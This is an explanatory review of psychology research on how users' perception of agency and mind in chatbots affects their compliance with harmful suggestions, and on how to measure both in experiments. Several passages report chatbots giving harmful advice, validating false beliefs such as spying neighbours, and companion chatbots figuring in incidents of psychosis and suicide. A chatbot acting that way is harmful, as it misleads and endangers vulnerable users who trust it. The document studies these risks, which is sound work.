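# How perceived agency in chatbots shapes user susceptibility to harmful suggestions

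## What it means to see agency in a chatbot, and why it might change compliance

Mind perception is the judgement that something has mental capacities, such as thinking, planning or feeling pain, whether or not it has them. People make this judgement about other people, animals, gods and now chatbots. Some users regard a chatbot as a machine for producing text, while others believe they are talking to someone. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction want to know whether this difference affects compliance, which means doing or accepting what the chatbot suggests. The question matters most when the suggestion is bad.

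Suppose two people with high blood pressure, Ana and Ben, tell the same chatbot that they feel well and ask whether they still need their tablets. It tells both of them that they can stop, which is wrong and could lead to a stroke. Ana thinks of the chatbot as a program that strings likely words together, while Ben thinks it has considered his situation. Because they got the same answer, any difference in what they do next must come from differences between them, possibly including their beliefs about the chatbot. Either belief could lead to stopping the tablets. Ben may follow the advice because he thinks the chatbot has considered his case, and Ana may follow it if she also believes that a program makes fewer mistakes than a busy doctor and has no reason to mislead anyone.

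In an experiment by Schechtman and colleagues, participants typed messages to a computer that gave scripted replies. The experimenters told some of them that they were talking to a program and others that they were talking to a person in the room next door. Those who thought they were talking to a person showed many more relationship-building behaviours. So a belief about the partner can change behaviour even when the replies are scripted. The experiment studied how people converse, though, and doesn't show that the same belief would make them more likely to take a partner's medical advice.

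### Two dimensions of mind

Ben's belief that someone is there could mean several things. The most common way of distinguishing them comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed web surveys about 13 characters, among them a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared two characters at a time on a single mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, and the surveys together covered 18 capacities. A factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, showed that the capacities fell into two groups.

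One group held hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven more capacities that mostly have to do with feeling. The authors named it experience, and perceived experience is how far a person thinks that something can feel. The other group held self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. This is agency, and perceived agency is how far a person thinks that something can think, plan and choose. (Some studies of chatbots measure much the same thing under the name "intelligence".)

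Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, so a character with more of one usually had more of the other. Keeping both dimensions is still useful because there were exceptions, such as God, to whom respondents gave a great deal of agency and little experience. The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw in it, the more painful they would find it to harm (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency).

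Chatbots are another exception, because people usually grant them some agency and next to no experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 US adults to rate 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. Average agency ratings for the AI systems ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock got 4 and an adult human 94. ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa did not differ reliably from one another in agency. On experience, participants rated ChatGPT level with a rock and Replika slightly higher. Ladak and colleagues note a similar pattern in the 2007 data, where participants rated the robot Kismet above a young chimpanzee on agency and about level with a dead person on experience.

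More recent samples show similar results. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum rated AI in general at 4.2 out of 7 for agency and 2.3 for experience. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 US participants rated the AI systems they use every day, and two-thirds put the capacity for pain and for pleasure at zero.

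These averages conceal a minority who see chatbots differently, and that minority may matter most for a question about harm. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries in which about a third had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. This is partly compatible with the rock-like scores, because "at some point" includes passing impressions, while a rating scale records the considered opinion of someone reading a two-sentence description. Banks and Li point to evidence that people may treat a machine as having a mind during an interaction and deny that belief outside it. If so, a questionnaire can miss how users see a chatbot when they take its advice.

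### Agency, intent and competence

Two other beliefs are easy to confuse with perceived agency. Perceived intent is the belief that a chatbot has aims of its own, kind or hostile. Perceived competence is the belief that it is good at its task. Ben could think that the chatbot reasons and still believe that it wants nothing, or that it is bad at medicine. Ana, who sees no mind in it, could rate its medical knowledge highly, just as people trust a calculator.

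The standard questions do not separate intent cleanly, because planning and desire are each related to both agency and experience. In the supplement to the 2007 paper, Gray and colleagues define planning as making plans and working toward a goal. It falls mainly under agency, with a loading (strength of association) of 0.82, against 0.55 for experience. They define desire as longing or hoping for things, and it falls mainly under experience (0.76, against 0.64 for agency). Neither definition specifies whose goal it is, or whether the goal is good for the person doing the rating. A user who rates a chatbot high on agency may think that it pursues the user's goals, its maker's or its own, and these beliefs could lead to quite different reactions to its advice.

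Perceived agency can also reflect competence. Among the AI systems that Ladak and colleagues tested, the two with the highest agency scores were Cicero and AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than any human. They suggest that the strategic games these systems play require long-term planning. People may also see a skilled performance and infer a mind behind it. If so, perceived agency and compliance could be correlated because good performance raises both.

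Human-like cues, such as a name, a voice or first-person speech, are design features that encourage users to anthropomorphize a chatbot, or attribute human traits to it, but they don't guarantee that users will. Banks and Li told half of their participants that a Replika companion had a deep mind and emotion, and told the other half that the same companion was a program without either. After 15 minutes of conversation, the changes in perceived mind did not differ reliably between the two groups, though with 23 people in each, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. The title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) indicates that people can attribute different mental capacities to the same model depending on how it is presented. People can also anthropomorphize a chatbot that has few human-like cues. Shevlin mentions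 a television producer who formed an intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Anthropic's general assistant Claude, which is fairly bland compared with companion apps.

Shevlin adds that attributions vary in sincerity. A reader of a novel sympathises with a character without believing the character exists, and many users of companion apps may be doing something similar. Shevlin calls such attributions ironic and contrasts them with unironic ones, which a person would stand by on reflection. Many users are probably unsure which kind theirs are. Ironic attributions can still affect what people do, just as people cry at films they know are fictional.

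### When people see a mind

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out a theory of when people anthropomorphize, which may explain why Ben sees a mind where Ana does not. The theory has one cognitive factor and two motives.

The cognitive factor is called elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, both from being human and from observing others, so they first use this knowledge to make sense of something unfamiliar. They keep using it until they have a better model. A chatbot that writes fluent sentences brings this knowledge to mind strongly, because until recently only people wrote that way. Someone who knows how a language model produces text has another explanation available, but may not use it in the middle of a conversation.

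One of the motives in the theory is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and predict what an agent will do. Thinking of a system as wanting or deciding something is a quick way to predict what it will do. The theory therefore implies that users should anthropomorphize more when a chatbot surprises them or when a lot depends on what it does next.

The remaining motive is the need for company. Epley told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper at the University of Chicago, that in a set of experiments lonely people were more likely to see human-like traits in non-human agents. This finding may not fully apply to chatbots. Banks and Li found little or no evidence that loneliness strengthened the link between seeing a mind in a companion and seeing it as good company, again with only 46 people.

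The theory explains why the same person may see more mind in a chatbot on one evening than on another, and why some people have a lasting tendency to anthropomorphize things, which psychologists call dispositional anthropomorphism. It also complicates comparisons between users, because perceived agency and compliance can occur together without one causing the other. A lonely user may see more mind in a chatbot but follow its suggestions because refusing might spoil their only conversation of the day. A confused user may see a mind in the system because it is hard to predict, and follow its advice because they find everything else hard to predict too.

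### How perceived agency could raise compliance

The simplest mechanism is an inference about competence. Ben thinks the chatbot can reason, so he expects its answers to be good and acts on them. If this is the mechanism, agency affects compliance only through perceived competence. Among users who think the chatbot equally good at medicine, those who see more agency in it should comply no more than the others, and clear evidence of a mistake should quickly reduce compliance. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) has a similar model, in which perceived intelligence links students' anxiety to their trust in a machine, though people can report trust without acting on it. The inference serves users well as long as the chatbot is right. Otherwise it leads to overreliance, which means following a system's wrong advice. Users have trouble telling when the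 advice is wrong because, like Ben with the tablets, they ask about things they don't know well enough to check.

A rival account does not require users to believe that a chatbot has a mind. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford proposed that people apply social rules to computers automatically, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that this habit is very common, that simple equipment can trigger it, and that thinking does not stop it. They reasoned that for most of human history only living creatures, and mostly other people, behaved socially. In their view, people therefore evolved to react to social signals without checking where they came from.

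The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the original study, students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some students evaluated the computer on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. The first group gave it 5.6 out of 10 on average and the second 4.5, even though the computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

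There were only ten people in each of those groups. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, and both groups gave 5.7. Heyselaar interprets this to mean that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it, but also raises the possibility that people today assume all computers are connected, so both groups were being polite. Either way, the result casts doubt on the original claim that the response is universal and that experience makes no difference.

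It is less clear what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still hold for them because they are still a new technology and give far richer social signals than a desktop computer did. *One size fits all* (2026) suggests otherwise, since its participants treated robots less considerately than people usually treat one another, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. Users may also be learning separate habits for talking to machines. Because people now use chatbots daily, the argument from novelty gets weaker every year, though this does not weaken the argument from richer social signals.

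Politeness leads to compliance if turning down a suggestion feels rude, or if a user feels obliged to return a favour. Among the studies that did find a social response, Heyselaar lists one in which a lost robot asked people for help, which is fairly close to compliance. If the habit is really automatic, Ana and Ben should both comply more when the chatbot has more human-like cues, whatever they believe about its mind. Users should also find it easier to say no outside the conversation, for example on a separate form.

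Banks and Li used the same reasoning to test whether habit or belief explains how people respond to machines as companions. If habit alone explains it, they argued, drawing attention to a machine's mind should not change how good a companion it seems. Describing the companion as having a mind raised ratings of feeling in step with it (p = 0.04) but did not significantly change ratings of feeling inspired or improved by it (p = 0.57). Habit and belief may therefore both play a role, in different parts of the same relationship. Lombard and Xu (2021) likewise propose combining mindless response and anthropomorphism in one framework.

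Deference to authority differs from both of these. People follow a doctor, a teacher or a police officer partly because of the role, and sometimes against their own judgement. Someone who defers may act without changing their mind about the facts, unlike someone who is persuaded because they believe an adviser is competent. Perceived agency could be a precondition for deference, since it is odd to think something is entitled to give instructions if it cannot judge or decide anything. If this account is right, a professional title or a commanding tone will raise compliance mainly among users like Ben, and some of them will comply while privately doubting the advice. Ladak and colleagues describe a Belgian man who had grown close to a chatbot called ELIZA, thought it sentient, asked it for moral advice about his anxiety over climate change, and died by suicide. His requests for moral advice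 look like deference but could equally reflect attachment, and a single case cannot show which.

Finally, people can blame an adviser they see as having agency. Gray and colleagues found that people link agency to deserving punishment, so Ben may feel that the chatbot is partly responsible for a decision made with its help, which would make a risky step easier to take. If so, the effect should be larger when someone else could be hurt or when Ben will have to justify the decision afterwards. It should be smaller when Ben is told beforehand that Ben alone will be responsible for the outcome.

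The evidence for the first step, that people hold AI systems more responsible when they see more agency in them, is rather weak. Ladak and colleagues did find this effect, but perceived experience had about as large an effect. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to act as mock jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of business data. Of the 190 participants in this analysis, 36% assigned the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The size of that share was almost unrelated to how much agency they saw in AI (a correlation of 0.12, with a margin of error that includes zero). However, the participants were judging incidents involving other people, and they rated the agency of the AI systems they use themselves, not of those in the cases.

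The same experiment suggests that people who count on a chatbot to take the blame may still be blamed themselves. The researchers next told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they then moved at least part of its share to the person who had used it or to the victim, rather than to the company that had deployed it. Much of this shift was arithmetic, because the other shares had to grow once the AI's share was removed. In 27% of the cases, the shift was larger than the arithmetic required.

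### How it could lower compliance

If Ben comes to see the chatbot as a mind with aims of its own, he may begin to wonder what it gains from its advice. This suspicion depends on perceived intent rather than agency as such, so it should appear almost only where the chatbot or its maker might gain something, such as when it recommends a paid product or asks for personal details. The effect should reverse if the user thinks the chatbot's aims are kind. A user who believes that a companion chatbot cares about them has a reason to follow its advice that Ana lacks. A study that measures only agency could therefore find no average effect even if suspicion strongly reduces compliance and affection strongly increases it.

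Perceived experience could lower compliance in another way. People commonly expect feelings to distort judgement, so an adviser that can be hurt or afraid may seem less dependable. If users reason this way, a chatbot that appears to feel should have less influence where they want unemotional advice, such as on doses or investments, but not necessarily on how to word an apology.

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports that people became more willing to use algorithms for subjective tasks after reading that algorithms can detect and understand human emotions. This is only an apparent counterexample, because understanding how others feel belongs to agency in the 2007 analysis (a loading of 0.83, against 0.54 for experience). Users may welcome a chatbot that reads emotions well but distrust one that has them. Designers who write "empathetic" into a persona rarely specify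 which of these they mean.

However, believing that a chatbot can feel may also create closeness. In Banks and Li's data, people who began with a stronger belief that AI can feel were more likely to feel in step with the companion afterwards, while belief that AI can think was associated with seeing the companion as a source of inspiration and self-improvement. They ran this analysis after the fact on a small sample, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, perceived experience could reduce a chatbot's influence as an expert but increase its influence as a friend.

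### Why a mere tool can persuade as well

All of this concerns Ben, but Ana is not safe just because she sees only a program. The machine heuristic is a snap judgement that people make about a source because it is a machine. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book airline tickets through either a machine agent or a human one, and found them more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, this was true only of people who already believed that machines are more trustworthy. Sundar suggested that people may think machines do not gossip or try to misuse their data. On this account, people who see no mind in a machine have nobody's motives to suspect. But Sundar also pointed out that the people who build and run the machine may well have motives, and can take advantage of this trust.

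The judgement can also go against the machine. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, identified six groups of descriptions that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Users have reason to follow an adviser that seems expert and fair, but not one that seems rigid, at least when their case is unusual.

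Which version a user applies therefore matters, and it probably depends on the question. Whether to stop taking a tablet can look like a matter of fact, with a number and a guideline behind it, so the positive version would make Ana more likely to follow the chatbot's answer. She would be less likely to follow its advice about leaving a marriage, because that looks like a matter of judgement and the negative version would apply. This creates a problem for tool framing, which means telling users that a chatbot is an instrument or a program and not a companion or a person. Tool framing may remove Ben's reasons for complying while giving Ana reasons to comply. The airline experiment compared a machine with a human, not a chatbot that seems to have a mind with one that does not, so extending its findings to the second comparison is an assumption.

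### Kinds of harmful suggestion

A harmful suggestion is one that would hurt the user or others, or leave the user with a dangerous false belief. The advice to Ana and Ben would hurt the user, as would encouragement to starve or self-harm. Other suggestions would hurt someone else, such as encouragement to attack a relative or deceive a customer. Others encourage a false belief without asking for any action. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user that the neighbours are spying on them, or assure them that a lump is nothing to worry about. Shevlin notes that relationships with companion chatbots have played a part in incidents involving psychosis, suicide and attempted murder, and that users' conviction that the chatbot was conscious often triggered these incidents or made them worse.

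Each mechanism should matter more for some harms than for others. Politeness may be enough to make someone accept a restaurant tip, but probably few people would injure themselves to avoid being rude. Shifting responsibility matters most when the victim is a third person, because then there is guilt to share. Inferring that the chatbot is competent is most dangerous when the user can't see the harm, as with the tablets and the lump, and does little to make a plainly violent suggestion more persuasive. False beliefs can build up over weeks of agreeable conversation, so there is often no moment of decision at which a user might stop and think. One such belief may be that the chatbot is conscious and cares about the user, in which case seeing a mind in it is part of the harm as well as a possible cause.

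## Measuring perceived agency and compliance

Researchers studying people like Ana and Ben have to measure how much agency each person sees in the chatbot and how far each follows its advice. Measuring dispositional anthropomorphism also helps, because people have this tendency before the study begins, so the chatbot's performance during the study cannot have caused it.

### The general tendency to anthropomorphize

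The best-known measure is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced in *Who Sees Human?*. It has 15 questions in the same form, such as "To what extent does a car have free will?" Participants answer each from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), and their answers add up to a score between 0 and 150. The questions cover five traits: free will, intentions, emotions, consciousness and a mind of one's own. Each trait comes up once for an animal, once for a technology and once for something in nature, so participants also rate the intentions of cows and the free will of mountains.

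Researchers can add 15 control questions about ordinary properties, such as how durable a forest is or how good-looking the average robot is. The answers help identify people who rate everything highly.

The IDAQ has good reliability, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, found an alpha of 0.87 among 289 UK residents, and Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, found 0.80 among 108 people. Scores are also reasonably stable over time, according to Dacey and Coane (2023) in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*. Waytz and colleagues reported in 2010, long before chatbots like today's,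 that scores predict how much people trust an agent and how far it influences them, which gives the questionnaire some connection with compliance.

The total score can be misleading. Someone who gives all five animals a 10 and everything else a 0 scores 50, and so does someone who gives the animals a 0 and the ten other things a 5, but only the second person sees minds in machines. The first may just know that animals have minds, as Dacey and Coane point out. For a study of chatbots, it therefore makes sense to use only the five technology questions, which cover technology in general, television sets, robots, cars and computers. Scores on these questions range from 0 to 50. A shorter questionnaire is usually less reliable, though, and this one still doesn't measure views about chatbots specifically.

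Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of scales for research on human–robot interaction, gave the questionnaire 69% on their checklist in the entry *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). They marked it down partly because its developers did not explain how they decided on the number of factors. Roberts and colleagues mention a different criticism, that people have to think about what "having a mind" means before they can say whether a tree has one, so the score may partly reflect how comfortable they are with abstract questions. They therefore also used the 20-item Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (alpha = 0.93), which covers everyday experiences, such as feeling as a child that a toy was in a bad mood.

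A person's general tendency to anthropomorphize may also be a poor predictor of how they see a particular target. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people from Germany, Canada and Denmark took a nine-question version of the IDAQ, and their scores did not reliably predict how much they anthropomorphized house fronts (p = 0.38). IDAQ scores were better predictors in *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robots as pets, where they accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4% in how willing people were to have one as a companion.

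Six per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Suppose the IDAQ has the same correlation with perceived agency in a chatbot, and perceived agency has a correlation of 0.3 with compliance. If the disposition affects compliance only through perceived agency, its correlation with compliance will be 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. A study would need about 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A smaller study that finds no link between the IDAQ and compliance is therefore weak evidence that perceived agency doesn't matter.

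### Ratings of a particular chatbot

Researchers can measure perceived agency by asking participants about the chatbot itself. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, adapted a questionnaire by Waytz and colleagues so that participants rated whether chatbots have traits such as intentions, desires, beliefs and free will. David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) considered existing measures too abstract for many adults as well as for children, so *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* uses six simple statements about one specific object.

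Both of these measure anthropomorphism in general. To measure perceived agency, researchers have to ask about separate mental capacities. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 US adults without AI expertise to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from getting hungry to working toward a goal, on a scale of 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Forty ratings per person are hard to use, so researchers group the capacities with a factor analysis, as Gray and colleagues did, and average the ratings within each group.

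*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) compared users of a companion chatbot with non-users, and its results illustrate why a single average score for "mind" is not enough. Users rated the chatbot's capacity for experience much higher than non-users did (3.60 against 1.96), but rated its agency, if anything, slightly lower (3.61 against 3.91, p = 0.16). An overall score would have shown only that users see more mind in the chatbot. A researcher might then have attributed an effect on compliance to the chatbot's apparent reasoning when it came from its apparent feelings.

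Perceived agency and perceived experience can affect each other even when they are measured separately. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that presenting an AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, a stronger effect than autonomy had on perceived sentience. A researcher who gives a chatbot feelings to study perceived experience should therefore check whether perceived agency has also risen.

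### Two dimensions or three

Psychologists disagree about how many groups people sort mental capacities into. Gray and colleagues found two, agency and experience, but Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that this result depends on how Gray and colleagues asked their questions. Asking people to compare characters on one capacity at a time shows how they rank the characters, but not whether someone who thinks a robot can feel pain will also think it can feel joy.

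Weisman and colleagues reversed the procedure. Each participant in their first study judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities. They chose a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what these can do, and disagreement is what reveals which capacities go together. They repeated the study, then had people judge both characters side by side, and finally used 21 characters, from an adult human to a stapler. All four studies, with more than 1,400 participants in total, produced three groups:

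- Body: hunger, pain, tiredness, fear and other capacities linked to biological needs.
- Heart: embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also telling right from wrong and self-restraint.
- Mind: remembering, seeing, making choices and working toward a goal.

So each group contains some of what Gray and colleagues called agency and some of what they called experience. Weisman and colleagues also repeated the original procedure and found the same two dimensions, so neither result is a fluke. They suggest that people may use the two dimensions to compare beings and the three to think about one being's mind.

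The results for chatbots so far favour two groups of capacities. Three might have been expected, because a study in which many users rate one chatbot resembles Weisman's procedure more than Gray's. According to Chen and colleagues, Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that two dimensions, experience and intelligence, were enough to describe ratings of ChatGPT. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also used two factors, Thinking and Experience, in a study of 529 people. The participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on Thinking, but not above adults. There may be no third group because hardly anyone thinks a chatbot has bodily capacities such as hunger. If nearly everyone gives these capacities the lowest rating, the ratings vary too little to form a separate group.

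The choice affects how researchers score items. Chen and colleagues sorted most of their items by Weisman's results for the 21 characters, so "reasoning about things" and "doing computations" count towards heart, along with feeling depressed, while "having intentions" counts towards body, along with hunger. This grouping makes sense for a range of characters that includes goats and staplers, but a designer who wants to know whether users think a chatbot can reason should look at the reasoning item itself.

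Sorting mental capacities into three groups doesn't isolate perceived intent any better than sorting them into two. In Weisman's study of 21 characters, "having intentions" was associated almost equally with body (0.49), heart (0.47) and mind (0.44). A study of suspicion or affection needs separate questions about whose goals the chatbot pursues and whether it means the user well.

### The Godspeed scales

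Many researchers instead use the Godspeed scales, which were designed for robots. Participants rate where a robot falls between opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". Separate scales cover anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The scales are quick to fill in and fairly reliable for chatbots. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reports an alpha of 0.84 for five ratings added into a score between 0 and 25.

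None of the scales measures only perceived agency. The intelligence scale comes closest, but one of its word pairs is "incompetent" and "competent", so even a user like Ana may give a chatbot a high score.

It is better to ask about competence separately, for example by having participants estimate how many medical questions out of 100 the chatbot would answer correctly. Researchers can then compare users who think the chatbot is equally accurate but see different amounts of agency in it. But if users think the chatbot is accurate *because* they think it can reason, holding perceived accuracy constant removes part of the effect of perceived agency. Researchers should therefore report the result both with and without this adjustment.

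Using several scales also makes it easy to overinterpret a result on one of them. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated an AI chatbot after several days of friendly chat with it and after a period of journaling. Animacy ratings were reliably higher after the chat (3.28 against 3.00, p = 0.019), but anthropomorphism ratings were not (3.20 against 2.98, p = 0.078). The two differences, 0.28 and 0.22 points, are too close to support the conclusion that friendly chat makes a chatbot seem more alive but not more human.

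### How brief exposure changes the ratings

Perceived agency can change within minutes, so it matters when participants rate it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone have studied this since 2023. Ladak and colleagues report that in the group's early work on ChatGPT, people gave it more agency than experience, and both ratings rose after they had seen three prompts with its replies. Reinecke reports in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that the researchers told participants a language model had produced the text. So the increase can't be due to people mistaking the chatbot for a person.

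In 2026, the same team published four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of replies, and others chatted with a model. In *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a summary for Psychology Today, Pazhoohi reports that exposure generally raised perceived agency and sometimes perceived experience. Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than live chat. Pazhoohi's explanation is that many people asked the live chat plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the selected examples included humour and creativity.

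The team also asked whether the disposition moderates the effect, meaning whether the change in ratings after exposure depends on a person's IDAQ score. For example, if exposure raised perceived agency from 20 to 25 among people with low scores and from 40 to 55 among people with high scores, the disposition would moderate the effect, because the low scorers gained 5 points and the high scorers gained 15. If both groups gained 5 points, the high scorers would still see more agency in the chatbot, but there would be no moderation.

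The title of the 2023 preprint states that the tendency to anthropomorphize moderates the effect. In summarizing the later experiments, Pazhoohi claims only that people who anthropomorphize more attribute more mind to AI systems, which could be true without any moderation. So the evidence that exposure raises perceived agency is stronger than the evidence that it does so especially in people prone to anthropomorphism. Reinecke also reports a larger effect among frequent users of language models, but these people were not assigned to use them frequently. They may use chatbots more because they already see more agency in them.

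The main lesson for study design is that five minutes of open-ended chat can be a different treatment for each participant. Someone who asks for a poem and someone who asks for a postcode may form different impressions of the same chatbot. Giving everyone the same opening task avoids this. It also helps to have some participants rate the chatbot twice without seeing it in between, since ratings can change merely because people have thought about the question.

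### Switch rate and weight of advice

To measure compliance, a researcher needs to know what participants would have done without the advice. The simplest method is to have them answer a question, show them the chatbot's answer, and let them answer again. *Mind in the Machine* (2018), a study of a robot that made recommendations, also measured influence by how people changed their decisions.

For questions with a few fixed options, the measure of compliance is the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the chatbot's answer. Suppose Ben answers 20 questions and initially disagrees with the chatbot on 8. If he changes to its answer on 6 of those, his switch rate is 6/8, or 75%. The other 12 questions don't count because he had already chosen the chatbot's answer on his own.

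For numerical answers, such as doses, prices or probabilities, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Weight of advice is how far the participant moved divided by how far they would have had to move to adopt the advice completely. If a participant's first answer is 40, the chatbot's advice is 80 and the final answer is 70, the weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

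The formula can give odd results. If the advice is 80 and the participant moves away from it, from 40 to 30, the weight is −0.25. If they move from 79 to 82, the weight is 3, although they barely changed their mind. When the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers should decide before collecting data whether to drop such cases or limit the weights to between 0 and 1, because a few extreme values can change the average.

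Different responses can also produce the same average. A mean weight of advice of 0.5 may come from participants who all moved halfway towards the chatbot's answer, or from a group in which half ignored it and half adopted it. This difference matters for harmful advice because someone who moves halfway towards a dangerous dose may still be safe, while someone who adopts it is not. Some people also change their answers when given a second chance, even without advice, so the study should include some questions on which the chatbot gives none.

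### Counting good and bad advice separately

Neither measure shows whether following the advice was wise. In the example with 40, 80 and 70, the weight of advice is 0.75 whatever the correct answer is. If the correct answer is 75, the participant's error fell from 35 to 5 after the advice, but if it is 45, the error rose from 5 to 25.

Two invented users, Carla and Dev, illustrate the problem with switch rates. Each disagrees with the chatbot 20 times. The chatbot's advice is good in 10 of these cases and bad in the other 10.

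| | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Overall switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% |
| Dev | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Carla and Dev accept advice at the same overall rate, but Dev accepts five times as much bad advice as Carla. He also rejects half of the good advice, so telling him to trust the chatbot less would prevent some errors but lead him to miss some correct answers. He needs help telling good advice from bad.

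If perceived agency makes people more willing to follow whatever a chatbot suggests, they should follow more of both the good and the bad advice. If it makes them examine the advice as they would a colleague's, they may follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, and the overall compliance rate may not change. A study in which nearly all of the advice is good can't detect overreliance, however many people it includes.

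Counting switches to good and bad advice separately also corrects for differences in knowledge. When a user and a chatbot disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. An expert therefore disagrees mostly when the chatbot's advice is bad, while a beginner often disagrees when it is good. For this reason alone, the expert may switch less often overall. If experts also see less agency in chatbots, perceived agency will appear to raise compliance even if it has no effect.

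### Stated trust and the order of questions

Many researchers ask people how far they trust a chatbot, which is much easier than observing their behavior, but people are not always good at reporting what influences them. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, had 42 people predict where an industrial robot's arm would go. For 28 of them, a screen on the robot displayed eyes or arrows that pointed to the target. Twenty of the 28 said they used these cues only sometimes or never, but eye-tracking showed that people who looked at the cues more made faster predictions.

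Stated trust also changed in unexpected ways, falling after a round without errors and rising after a round in which the cues twice pointed the wrong way, possibly because people were getting used to the arm's movements and few of them noticed the errors. Although a robot arm does not give advice, chatbot users' stated trust could also differ from their behaviour. They may say they treat a chatbot's answers with caution and then act on them, or praise it and follow none of its suggestions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measure both how people rate a model's mental states and whether they take its advice.

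The timing of the agency rating can create a false link between perceived agency and compliance. Participants who rate the chatbot after following its advice may give it a high score to justify their decision, or a low one if the advice has just turned out to be wrong. In both cases, compliance or its result has changed perceived agency rather than the reverse. Asking beforehand avoids this but may prompt participants to think of the chatbot as having a mind. A reasonable compromise is to have participants chat with the bot about something neutral, rate it, do an unrelated task and only then get the advice. Having a randomly chosen group skip the rating will show whether rating the chatbot changes how people respond to its advice.

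### Testing harmful advice without harming anyone

The advice that matters most is the hardest to test. Researchers may not tell people with high blood pressure to stop taking their tablets to see who complies. Participants also can't properly consent to receiving false advice if they don't know it is false. Experiments therefore have to use substitutes, and the available substitutes depend on the kind of harm.

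Researchers can most easily imitate suggestions that leave the user with a false belief, for example by having a chatbot give wrong answers to factual questions unrelated to health. They must correct the errors before participants leave, because people may otherwise go on believing them. To study harm to others, researchers can have participants decide whether to follow advice that would reduce another person's bonus payment, then pay the bonus in full regardless. To study harm to the user, they can use a small loss of money or a decision on behalf of an imaginary patient. Even mild encouragement to self-harm is off limits, because some participants may be vulnerable without the researchers knowing it.

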